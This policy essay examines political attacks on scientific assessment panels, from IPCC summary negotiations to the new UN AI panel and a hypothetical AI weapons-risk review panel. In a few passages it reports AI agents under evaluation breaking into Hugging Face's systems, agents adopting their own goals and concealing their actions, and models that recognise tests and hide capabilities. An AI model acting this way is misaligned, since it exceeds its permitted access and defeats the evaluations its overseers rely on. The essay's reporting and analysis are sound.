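Most officials will never open a report of 2,000 pages, so governments argue hardest over the summary. They start earlier, however, when they approve the report's outline. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, notes that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel" at that stage. Once scientists have drafted the summary and governments have commented in writing, delegates and authors meet for about a week and go through it together:

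1. The chair opens a sentence or figure for discussion, and delegates ask for changes.
2. The authors accept a change, suggest other wording or explain why the underlying report does not support it.
3. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they talk to the authors in a huddle at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many are, the chair sends the passage to a contact group, a separate meeting run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.
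4. The passage returns to the full meeting, which approves it if nobody objects.
5. If no wording satisfies everyone, delegates can record the disagreement or agree to delete the passage.

Authors have some power in these sessions, because forcing a change on them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from another IPCC summary. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day. But authors cannot make governments keep a sentence. Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's group on climate impacts, says in the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only take them out.

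### What governments removed in Berlin

The most closely studied approval session took place in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met to approve the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, and Zou Ji, a Chinese colleague, had led the writing of the section on international cooperation. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins 2014) describes what happened to that section.

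Delegates reached his section at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night and would not discuss it in the full meeting. The chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. Several of its members, perhaps most, said they were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, and they rejected anything that might weaken their positions there. The group cut almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence removed. The full meeting approved what was left at about three in the morning.

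Stavins is describing cuts to his own work, but the IPCC's leaders did not dispute his account. The report's three co-chairs confirm in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that delegates deleted text because governments were unlikely to approve it, and add that the authors had agreed to the final version. Stavins told the Pulitzer Center that he had agreed only because a refusal would have "brought down the house of cards". His agreement is therefore weak evidence that he thought the text was adequate.

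One passage that caused conflict was about how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Governments that had negotiated the treaty were deciding what the summary could say about its results. Stavins calls this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and blames the procedure, not the delegates, who were doing their jobs.

Governments also fought over a graph that grouped countries by income and showed each group's emissions. According to Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, developing countries feared that such graphs would help industrialised countries avoid their historical responsibility for climate change. This objection deserves more sympathy, because how to group countries is partly a political choice. Emissions in emerging economies were rising quickly, but rich countries had emitted more since the industrial revolution, so a graph of recent trends would make different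 countries look responsible than a graph of historical totals. IPCC authors disagreed about the episode. Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) mentions two *Science* articles, by separate groups of them, on the country groupings and the politics of presenting the data.

The co-chairs confirmed that the deletions had not affected the substance of the chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer summary by the scientists. Stavins wrote that the approval process left both "completely untouched", which is slightly too strong, because the IPCC record of the meeting "noted the changes" to the underlying report, and the rules allow authors to edit chapters to match the approved summary. Readers who knew where to look could still find the deleted material. Carbon Brief, for example, took a graph comparing the emissions of industrialised and emerging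 economies from the Technical Summary.

A more favourable study of the approval process, by four researchers including Field, found that it usually made summaries a little longer but clearer, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Field had helped to run that process. He told the Pulitzer Center that the approved text was entirely consistent with the science, though some sentences had picked up so many qualifications that they looked like Christmas trees. He and Stavins can both be right, because a summary may contain nothing false and still leave out most of what the scientists found about a subject.

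### An environment report without an agreed summary

In 2025 governments failed for the first time to agree on a summary of the Global Environment Outlook. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published the report every few years since 1997, each time with a summary that governments negotiated line by line. They met in Nairobi in late October to approve the latest summary, but gave up after five days. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to minutes cited in AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025). Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies.

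Robert Watson, whom IPCC members had voted out 23 years earlier, was one of the report's co-chairs. He told the BBC, in an interview reprinted by Kapital FM, that a small number of countries had "hijacked the process". He said the United States stayed away until the end, then joined by teleconference to say it disagreed with most of the report. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, regretted the outcome but defended the countries' right to disagree.

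Although the objectors had kept governments from endorsing the findings, UNEP published the full report on 9 December. It ran to about 1,240 pages and came with an executive summary and key messages, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub. It included a clear statement from the scientists that the world must eliminate fossil fuels over the coming decades, which would probably not have survived another week of negotiation.

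### Does approval amount to capture?

Defenders of approval say it binds governments to the science. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the IPCC's latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A delegate who has accepted a sentence at the IPCC should find it awkward to dispute it later in climate negotiations.

Approving a panel's summary does not prevent a government from disowning it later, though doing so can embarrass a government that cares about consistency. In 2018, the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had it recorded in the minutes that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

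Approval does not let any one government steer the findings, which also weakens the charge of capture. Each government can block a sentence, but it can change one only if the authors and every other delegation agree. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. The authors had expected resistance and prepared for it. *Changing climate change* reports that the passage was approved, though only after every other part of that year's summary.

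Whether government approval counts as capture depends on the subject. When governments review a finding about the atmosphere, they have interests at stake but are not judging themselves, and the authors can usually defend the text with evidence. When they review findings about their own treaties and policies, each can veto criticism of its own conduct. The Berlin cuts to the section on international cooperation were capture in that narrower sense, though no single country was in charge. On other subjects, governments have given up some freedom in exchange for their influence. They can disown a summary after approving it but cannot withdraw it, and campaigners have begun using approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

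## What opposition have international AI panels met?

Governments can draw on two international scientific assessments of AI, one by a UN panel and one commissioned by the British government. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership and declined to back the latest edition of the British-run report. Most of the other criticism has come from researchers and journalists asking who pays for the assessments and what interests the experts have.

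### How governments designed the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel has forty members, at most two of any nationality, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year it must publish a report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and it can issue shorter briefs when it sees a need. It cannot set rules or prescribe policy, and its mandate covers only non-military AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

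Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in an account published by the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. He says richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the official record is consistent with his account. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the developing countries' spokesman says the bloc showed "considerable flexibility", and the EU's spokesman emphasises the panel's scientific independence.

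The richer countries mostly got what they wanted. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the AI panel's text does not go to governments for approval, so they cannot delete findings they dislike. They also have less reason to defend the text.

Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, which pay for much AI research. Even so, four of the forty members work mainly for American technology firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists them at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of some of the people who know the most about how companies build these systems.

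Governments were also wary of the UN bureaucracy. Oweke says they did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy interests. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other UN agencies, but the UN does not review or approve the findings.

Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel should make its rules of procedure. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore decide how to handle conflicts of interest, choose evidence and settle disagreements. A few governments have held up the IPCC's timetable, which no single government can do to this panel. But because governments never agreed to the panel's rules, they can more easily say the rules do not deserve their trust.

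### The vote of February 2026

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the forty experts from more than 2,600 applicants after three UN bodies had reviewed them. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on his list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The members' terms run until February 2029.

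The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" new technologies. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the panel's selection had not been transparent, as Newsday reported.

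The complaint about regulation is weak, because the panel cannot regulate anything. Its findings might one day support rules that the United States opposes, but that is true of any research. The United States had also let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus six months earlier. It was willing to object alone, since on the same day it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

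The complaint about selection has more merit. The UN described its criteria and named the bodies that had reviewed the applications, but the Assembly had to accept or reject all forty names together, so a government could not oppose just one expert. However, neither account of the meeting mentions the American representative naming an unsuitable member or proposing a fairer way to choose.

A country can dispute a panel's authority without attacking the panel. Russia's argument that the OPCW could not assign blame for chemical attacks also had some legal basis. The AI panel had published nothing by February, so the United States had no evidence to respond to. But the United States did not suggest any change that would have made the panel acceptable, and offered only to work with "like-minded nations". That looks more like a political rejection of the panel than criticism of it. US opposition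 did not stop the appointments, since no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

Ukraine made a narrower objection. It had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, because of his links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The panel's page lists him as a managing director at that bank, Sberbank, where he is responsible for "Human-Centric AI", and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission.

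Ukraine's criticism was legitimate because it named a specific problem that others could check. Ukraine did not try to block the panel. It abstained and joined an EU statement welcoming the panel's creation. However, Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have disliked any Russian nominee. It did not object to Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, although a rule against government ties would have to apply to him as well as to the Russian nominee.

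Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China asked the panel to make capacity-building in poorer countries a "core issue". Both governments tried to influence the panel, but they did so in public and neither told it what to find.

### The July 2026 report on dangerous capabilities

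The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel is most definite about hacking in its findings on dangerous capabilities. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models found many unknown flaws in widely used software within a few weeks. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first.

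The report is much less certain about biological weapons. It says studies show that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". It lists malicious use of chemical and biological technologies among the subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Because its mandate is non-military, the panel also leaves out military uses of these technologies, though it can still discuss whether AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen.

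Safety testing is another weak point, according to the report. Companies design most of the tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and so could hide what they can do.

The panel presented the report to governments at a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. At the launch, Guterres had told them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). It is unclear how far they heeded him. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres and both co-chairs but no government. Governments' clearest statements about the panel still date from the February vote, before it had any findings.

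### Researchers' criticism of the report

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how the panel reached its conclusions. The panel's report says it represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. It does not explain how much agreement a finding needed or what happened to minority views, although documenting scientific disagreement is part of the panel's job. Britain had asked much the same question in February.

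Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel warns about companies testing their own models but then relies on companies' evidence. The passage on hacking supports their point, because it draws heavily on accounts by Anthropic and by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. These accounts may well be accurate, and there may be few others for an unreleased model. But the panel could have said more clearly which claims came from the developer.

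Their complaint that the report focuses too much on advanced AI and catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms is less convincing. Only one of its seven subject chapters is mainly about security, and that one also covers the environment. Others deal with jobs, human rights, children and languages that AI serves badly. The complaint applies better to the report's publicity. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, spoke of "catastrophic harm" at the launch, and the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says its central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep up with capabilities.

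Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel writes about AI as if nobody had built it, but he praises a passage that attributes harm to design and deployment decisions. This disagreement is about framing, and no test could settle it.

The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* disputes the UN report's claim that there are documented cases of AI-generated deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections. It says the source cited for this claim had found "no direct, quantifiable impact on election outcomes". If that is right, the panel overstated its evidence and ought to correct the sentence. Elsewhere, the report is more careful and notes that experts disagree about such cases.

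The report also contains a smaller error. It says monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, and calls this a surge of 1,000 per cent, when the increase was at least 1,300 per cent. Neither mistake affects the report's main conclusions, but the glacier error brought the IPCC months of bad publicity without affecting its main conclusions either. A panel that writes a broad assessment in about three months will probably make more mistakes.

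These objections are criticism rather than attacks. The critics point to particular passages or omissions, and Tucker and colleagues propose procedures that would apply whatever the panel found. They also say that the missing information is "not evidence of capture". Dignum had reason to want the panel to succeed, since she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

### The conflict-of-interest allegations

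On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

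Four days later, in the British news outlet Byline Times, Nafeez Ahmed accused the panel of having close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response, according to the headline of Ahmed (2026).

The panel's public disclosures settle only part of this. Its July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money Tucker and colleagues trace to the technology sector. The report does not give the amounts or terms of the donations. The members' page lists their main jobs, and none of them works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but neither the report nor the members' page includes their declarations. Neither source shows which members own shares in AI companies, or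 who funds the organisations they run, such as Bengio's research group LawZero.

The UN's acknowledgement is less damaging than it sounds, because the panel's rules allow for conflicts of interest and require members to disclose them. It would be hard to find forty leading AI experts with no financial ties to the industry. The bigger concern is that members may have helped write about companies in which they have an interest, and the panel has not published enough for outsiders to tell. The July report's section on open AI models, for instance, mentions models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Sberbank. One panel member works for Meta, one for Google DeepMind and one for Sberbank, and a fourth founded Alibaba's cloud business. The section also warns that nobody can recall an open model after its release, so it does not simply promote them, but a note of who drafted it would have helped.

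The September brief strongly criticizes how companies train AI agents, which counts against the theory that money from OpenAI's backers softened the findings. It does not rule out influence, however. Someone can invest in an AI company and still want governments to worry about AI, so some donors might welcome a harsh finding.

Ahmed's allegation counts as criticism if it leads to a demand for published declarations, a fair remedy that could clear the panel. It would become an attack if a government cited the donors as a reason to ignore the Hugging Face findings without saying what was wrong with them. In July, Tucker and colleagues had called disclosure by individual members "necessary to avoid accusations of undue industry influence". The panel had eleven weeks to act on this before Ahmed's article appeared. It could follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations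 in a database, or the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, advised by representatives of some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Governments do not approve the text line by line. The 2026 edition describes growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

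The report has international authors, but its secretariat is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In April 2025 Britain announced that it would give a £720,000 no-bid contract for work on the report to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. It said Mila had a "unique relationship" with him as the report's chair.

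Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research funding programme, and leads a LawZero project that the programme funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown who checks how they fit together. He found that two recent answers in the House of Lords did not settle this. The criticism is fair, though it gives no reason to think that the report's findings are wrong. The government could easily address it by publishing who approved the grant and whether Bengio stood aside.

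Bengio chairs both the UN panel and the Safety Report, and the panel's July report cites the Safety Report for several important points, including that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

More than 30 countries and international organisations supported the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to TIME in February 2026. Withholding support is not in itself an attack, and the US government does not seem to have disputed any particular finding. It also could not stop publication, because the report does not need every government's consent. Its absence still matters because it is the government best placed to make companies share the evidence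 that both reports lack, since American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts for 2025.

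## How could a panel reviewing AI weapons risk be attacked?

The proposed AI weapons-risk review panel would face the same attacks as earlier panels but would have fewer ways to answer them. It would depend on governments and AI companies for nearly all its evidence and would have to keep much of that evidence secret. Research on uplift is also so new and contradictory that a government unhappy with the panel's findings could usually find a respectable study to quote against them.

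### Evidence the panel could not publish

Most panels can answer doubters by showing their evidence. The IPCC, for instance, posts its drafts online. But if a panel found that an AI model had helped someone plan a biological weapon, it could not publish the conversation, because that might help other people do the same.

Researchers who study uplift already have this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even running a study of how much AI helps with weapons may break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often test models on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The results are safer to publish, but a government can object that the harmless task was too different from the real one.

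Someone also has to decide which findings are safe to publish. When the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised publication (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). On an international panel, the people deciding might come from countries that distrust one another, and any of them could call an embarrassing finding too dangerous to publish.

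The government's own assessment may be secret too. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give a nonprofit key documents it had sued for, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

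Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer who knew the threshold could stay just below it. But a panel reviewing such an assessment would have to ask the public to trust its judgement without publishing either the judgement or the test.

### Access through governments and developers

The UN's AI panel noted that AI companies design most of the tests of their own models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies also largely control which outsiders test their models, who pays and what becomes public. Outside evaluators often get very little time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

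Even the deepest access so far has been brief. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases, neither about weapons. One person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks examining how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. Later, METR and another group spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

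Both companies promised more in September 2026. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that they had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged the access weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

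An international panel would have less direct access to the evidence than any of these evaluators, because it would review a government's assessment, which would itself depend on what a company had shown the government. A government willing to share might worry that the company would stop cooperating if it did. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the British and American government institutes that test AI, similarly argues that sharing detailed results would build trust with foreign counterparts but could harm relations with developers. If the panel got nothing, the government and the company could blame each other, and the panel might be unable to tell which had refused.

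Dependence on access can also affect the review itself. Assessors may favour quick, quantitative tests over slower investigations, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A panel with ten days of access would have to choose tests it could finish in that time, and the reviewed government could then call the work superficial.

### Governments that withhold information

Research on other subjects gives some idea of which governments would cooperate. International organisations need scientific information from governments to deal with problems such as disease and pollution. In *Global Governance under Populism*, Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) found that governments with populist leaders provide less of this information, and that what they provide is less accurate. The researchers attribute this to these leaders' distrust of elites and of outside limits on national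 sovereignty.

IGCC, a University of California research institute, points out that populist governments also weaken the agencies that collect data, so the figures get worse whether or not anyone means to mislead. A thin assessment of an AI model might therefore mean that a government was hiding something, or only that it had lost the staff who knew how to do the testing.

Public hostility does not rule out cooperation. According to *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations*, populist leaders readily deal with international organisations in private while avoiding public arrangements such as IMF loan programmes, which lose them more support at home. A leader might denounce the review panel in a speech and still let officials send it test results.

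These findings may not fully apply to weapons. Governments of every kind keep weapons information secret, so a refusal to share it would be weaker evidence of a government's intentions than a refusal to share disease statistics.

### Experts with ties to companies or security agencies

A critic could object to most people qualified to sit on the panel. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Others depend on those companies for contracts. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

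The main uplift studies have similar connections to the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, works with Anthropic as an evaluator. Its researchers co-wrote a study that found large uplift, and they later reanalysed the Active Site trial, which had found little. A government that disliked the results could attack them just by listing these connections, even though the connections don't show that the results are biased.

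A panel that avoids experts with ties to companies often has to accept experts with ties to governments. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded American research centres check the government's cyber tests, because these centres do not rely on developers' money. But the centres already work with the agencies whose tests they would check. That may be acceptable within one country, but if their experts sat on an international panel, a rival government would probably call them agents of the United States.

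### Models that change before the review ends

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version of the model that the evaluators tested, and that each update needs a new evaluation. It is hard to run studies with human participants fast enough to keep up with new releases. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and companies released two new models during that time. The results came out six months after the trial ended.

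An international panel would probably take longer, because it would have to negotiate access and let the government comment on a draft. The government could then truthfully say that the panel had reviewed a model nobody used any more. This objection would be weaker if the panel had criticised the government's method and the government still used that method on newer models.

### Why honest experts disagree about uplift

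In February 2026 two studies of the same general question reached very different results. In the Active Site trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Four of the 77 people who had AI models and the internet completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

In the other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the novices with AI did better than the experts.

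Both results can be right, because answering a question about biology is different from doing the work by hand. But a government could quote the first study to play down the risk, and a rival could quote the second to raise the alarm.

The first study's headline finding of "no significant uplift" is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it does not mean that the trial found zero uplift. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

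Experts also disagreed about whether the novices failed because laboratory skill is hard to learn from text or because the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the trial had recorded 56 people with AI as asking for the right materials, but only 29 had a workable plan on their last attempt. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A government would have had good reason to base a reassuring assessment on the original trial in February, but much less reason by November.

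Researchers have not agreed on how to measure "uplift", the extra help AI gives non-experts trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with, how they score the results and how much uplift they treat as important. In their own study, AI-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but only one of four weapon categories met the test for significant uplift. The choice of participants also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions.

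The choice of comparison can by itself determine how much added risk an assessment finds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the developer's model with a rival's, not with the internet alone. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Comparing a model with what people can already get is a reasonable way to measure the extra risk of releasing it. But if every developer compares its model with the latest competitor, each may report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing. A panel could fairly call an assessment inadequate for using only this comparison, and the government could fairly reply that the comparison answered the question the government had asked.

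### An invented example

Every government and number in this example is fictional. Forty governments have set up a review panel with 15 experts and a budget of €20 million a year. State A, a major power with leading AI companies, pays a quarter of the budget, and its rival, State B, pays a fifth. Eight middle-sized members pay 5 per cent each, and 30 small ones pay 0.5 per cent each.

At least ten of the 15 experts must support a finding before the governments vote on whether to adopt it. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions. The same rule applies to renewing the panel's mandate every three years.

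State A has concluded that a new model from one of its companies gives little help to someone planning a biological attack. The experts vote 11 to 4 that this assessment is inadequate, but they do not say that the model is dangerous. They object that the government tested the model only with written questions and never measured how much it helped people.

### Cutting the budget

State A responds by withholding its €5 million. The other members could each pay a third more, or State B could offer to cover the full €5 million alone.

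| Member | Normal payment | If the others share the gap | If State B fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | €5 million (25%) | Nothing | Nothing |
| State B | €4 million (20%) | €5.33 million | €9 million (45%) |
| Each middle-sized member | €1 million (5%) | €1.33 million | €1 million |
| Each small member | €100,000 (0.5%) | €133,000 | €100,000 |

If nobody fills the €5 million gap in the panel's annual budget, its testing suffers most. Staff and secure premises cost €12 million a year, which normally leaves €8 million for tests, travel and meetings. In the first year, the panel can use its €2 million reserve, so it must cut €3 million from that €8 million, or more than a third. In the second year, the reserve is gone and it must cut the full €5 million, or nearly two-thirds.

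State A could do similar damage by paying late, which looks less hostile. The other members' €15 million and the reserve would cover normal spending for just over ten months, so a December payment would arrive after the panel had run out of money.

State B's offer to fill the gap would keep the work going, but the reviewed state's rival would then be paying for almost half of it. State A could reasonably object, even though its refusal to pay had caused the gap.

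State A's refusal to pay also gives State B more leverage over the panel. If State B withheld its €4 million as well, the panel's income would fall to €11 million, which would not cover even staff and premises. State B could therefore ask the panel to postpone a review of State B's models, and the panel would find it hard to refuse.

### Blocking the finding

If all 40 governments vote, adoption takes 27 votes, so State A needs 14 votes against to block it, its own and 13 others. Abstentions reduce that number. If *a* governments abstain, State A needs more than (40 − *a*)/3 votes against, so with ten abstentions, 11 are enough.

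Three abstentions thus have the same effect as one vote against, and they may be easier to get, because a government can abstain without openly defending State A. Suppose State A and eight allies vote against. If 13 governments abstain, the finding passes by 18 votes to nine, exactly the two-thirds it needs. If one more abstains, it fails with 17 votes to nine. State A might win abstentions by offering small members trade deals or cheap access to its AI models. Under a consensus rule, State A could block the finding with its own vote alone.

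With the same numbers, State A could close the panel when its mandate comes up for renewal. Even if State A loses the vote on the finding, a few months of lobbying may give its company enough time to replace the model.

### Discrediting the finding and capturing the panel

State A could try to discredit the finding by pointing out that the panel has not published its evidence, that the company has since updated the model and that a large trial found no significant uplift. All of this could be true without explaining why the government had never measured how much the model helped people. State A would be criticizing the panel if it named a flaw in the panel's reasoning and agreed to let experts from outside both countries examine the secret evidence, but it would be attacking the panel if it kept repeating that the evidence was secret while refusing to let anyone see it.

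State A could also target the panel's experts. If two of the 11 who supported the finding own shares in companies that compete with State A's, it would be fair to demand that they stand aside. But that would leave only nine supporters, one fewer than the rules require, so State A could overturn the finding without changing anyone's mind about the evidence.

State A could also try to capture the panel through its appointments. Six experts can block a finding by withholding their support. Four already disagree with the majority, perhaps for honest reasons, so State A needs only two more. If five seats come up for appointment each year, it might gain both in a single round. It could then leave the panel's budget and mandate alone, and the panel would keep publishing reports, but none would find State A's assessments inadequate.

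### How a rival could misuse the panel

State B, by contrast, wants to embarrass its competitor, State A, while preserving the panel. It could start by exaggerating the panel's findings, for example by announcing that the panel had proved State A's model to be a weapon. The panel would then have to correct its most enthusiastic supporter or appear to agree.

State B could also influence which assessments the panel reviews. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier project that found no developer's report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. If most assessments would fail a strict review, being chosen for one is damaging in itself. Suppose the panel can do four reviews a year, and State B and its friends get three of them directed at State A. Each review might be accurate, but together they would make State A look unusually careless. State B might also press for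 publication just before State A's company signs a large contract abroad.

The most serious problem is spying. The reviewers would see how State A tests its models, perhaps how the company built them, and where their safeguards fail. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators working inside a company will probably come across sensitive information, sometimes by accident. An expert from State B could pass this information to State B's companies, which would save them years of work, or to its intelligence service, which could exploit the weaknesses. State B's government might pressure an expert who had joined in good faith to do the same.

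State A would therefore have a fair complaint if the panel sent someone from State B to inspect State A's most advanced model. State A could show that secrecy was its real concern by accepting a team with the same powers from other countries, and then accepting that team's conclusions. If it rejected every team, the spying risk would look like an excuse. State B could be tested in a similar way, since if it demands deep access to State A's models, it should allow the same access to its own.

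State A could also falsely accuse the panel of spying. The panel might have records of everything its experts had opened and copied, but publishing those records could reveal what State A wanted to protect. Other governments would then have to decide whom to believe without seeing them.

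## What would protect such a panel, and at what cost?

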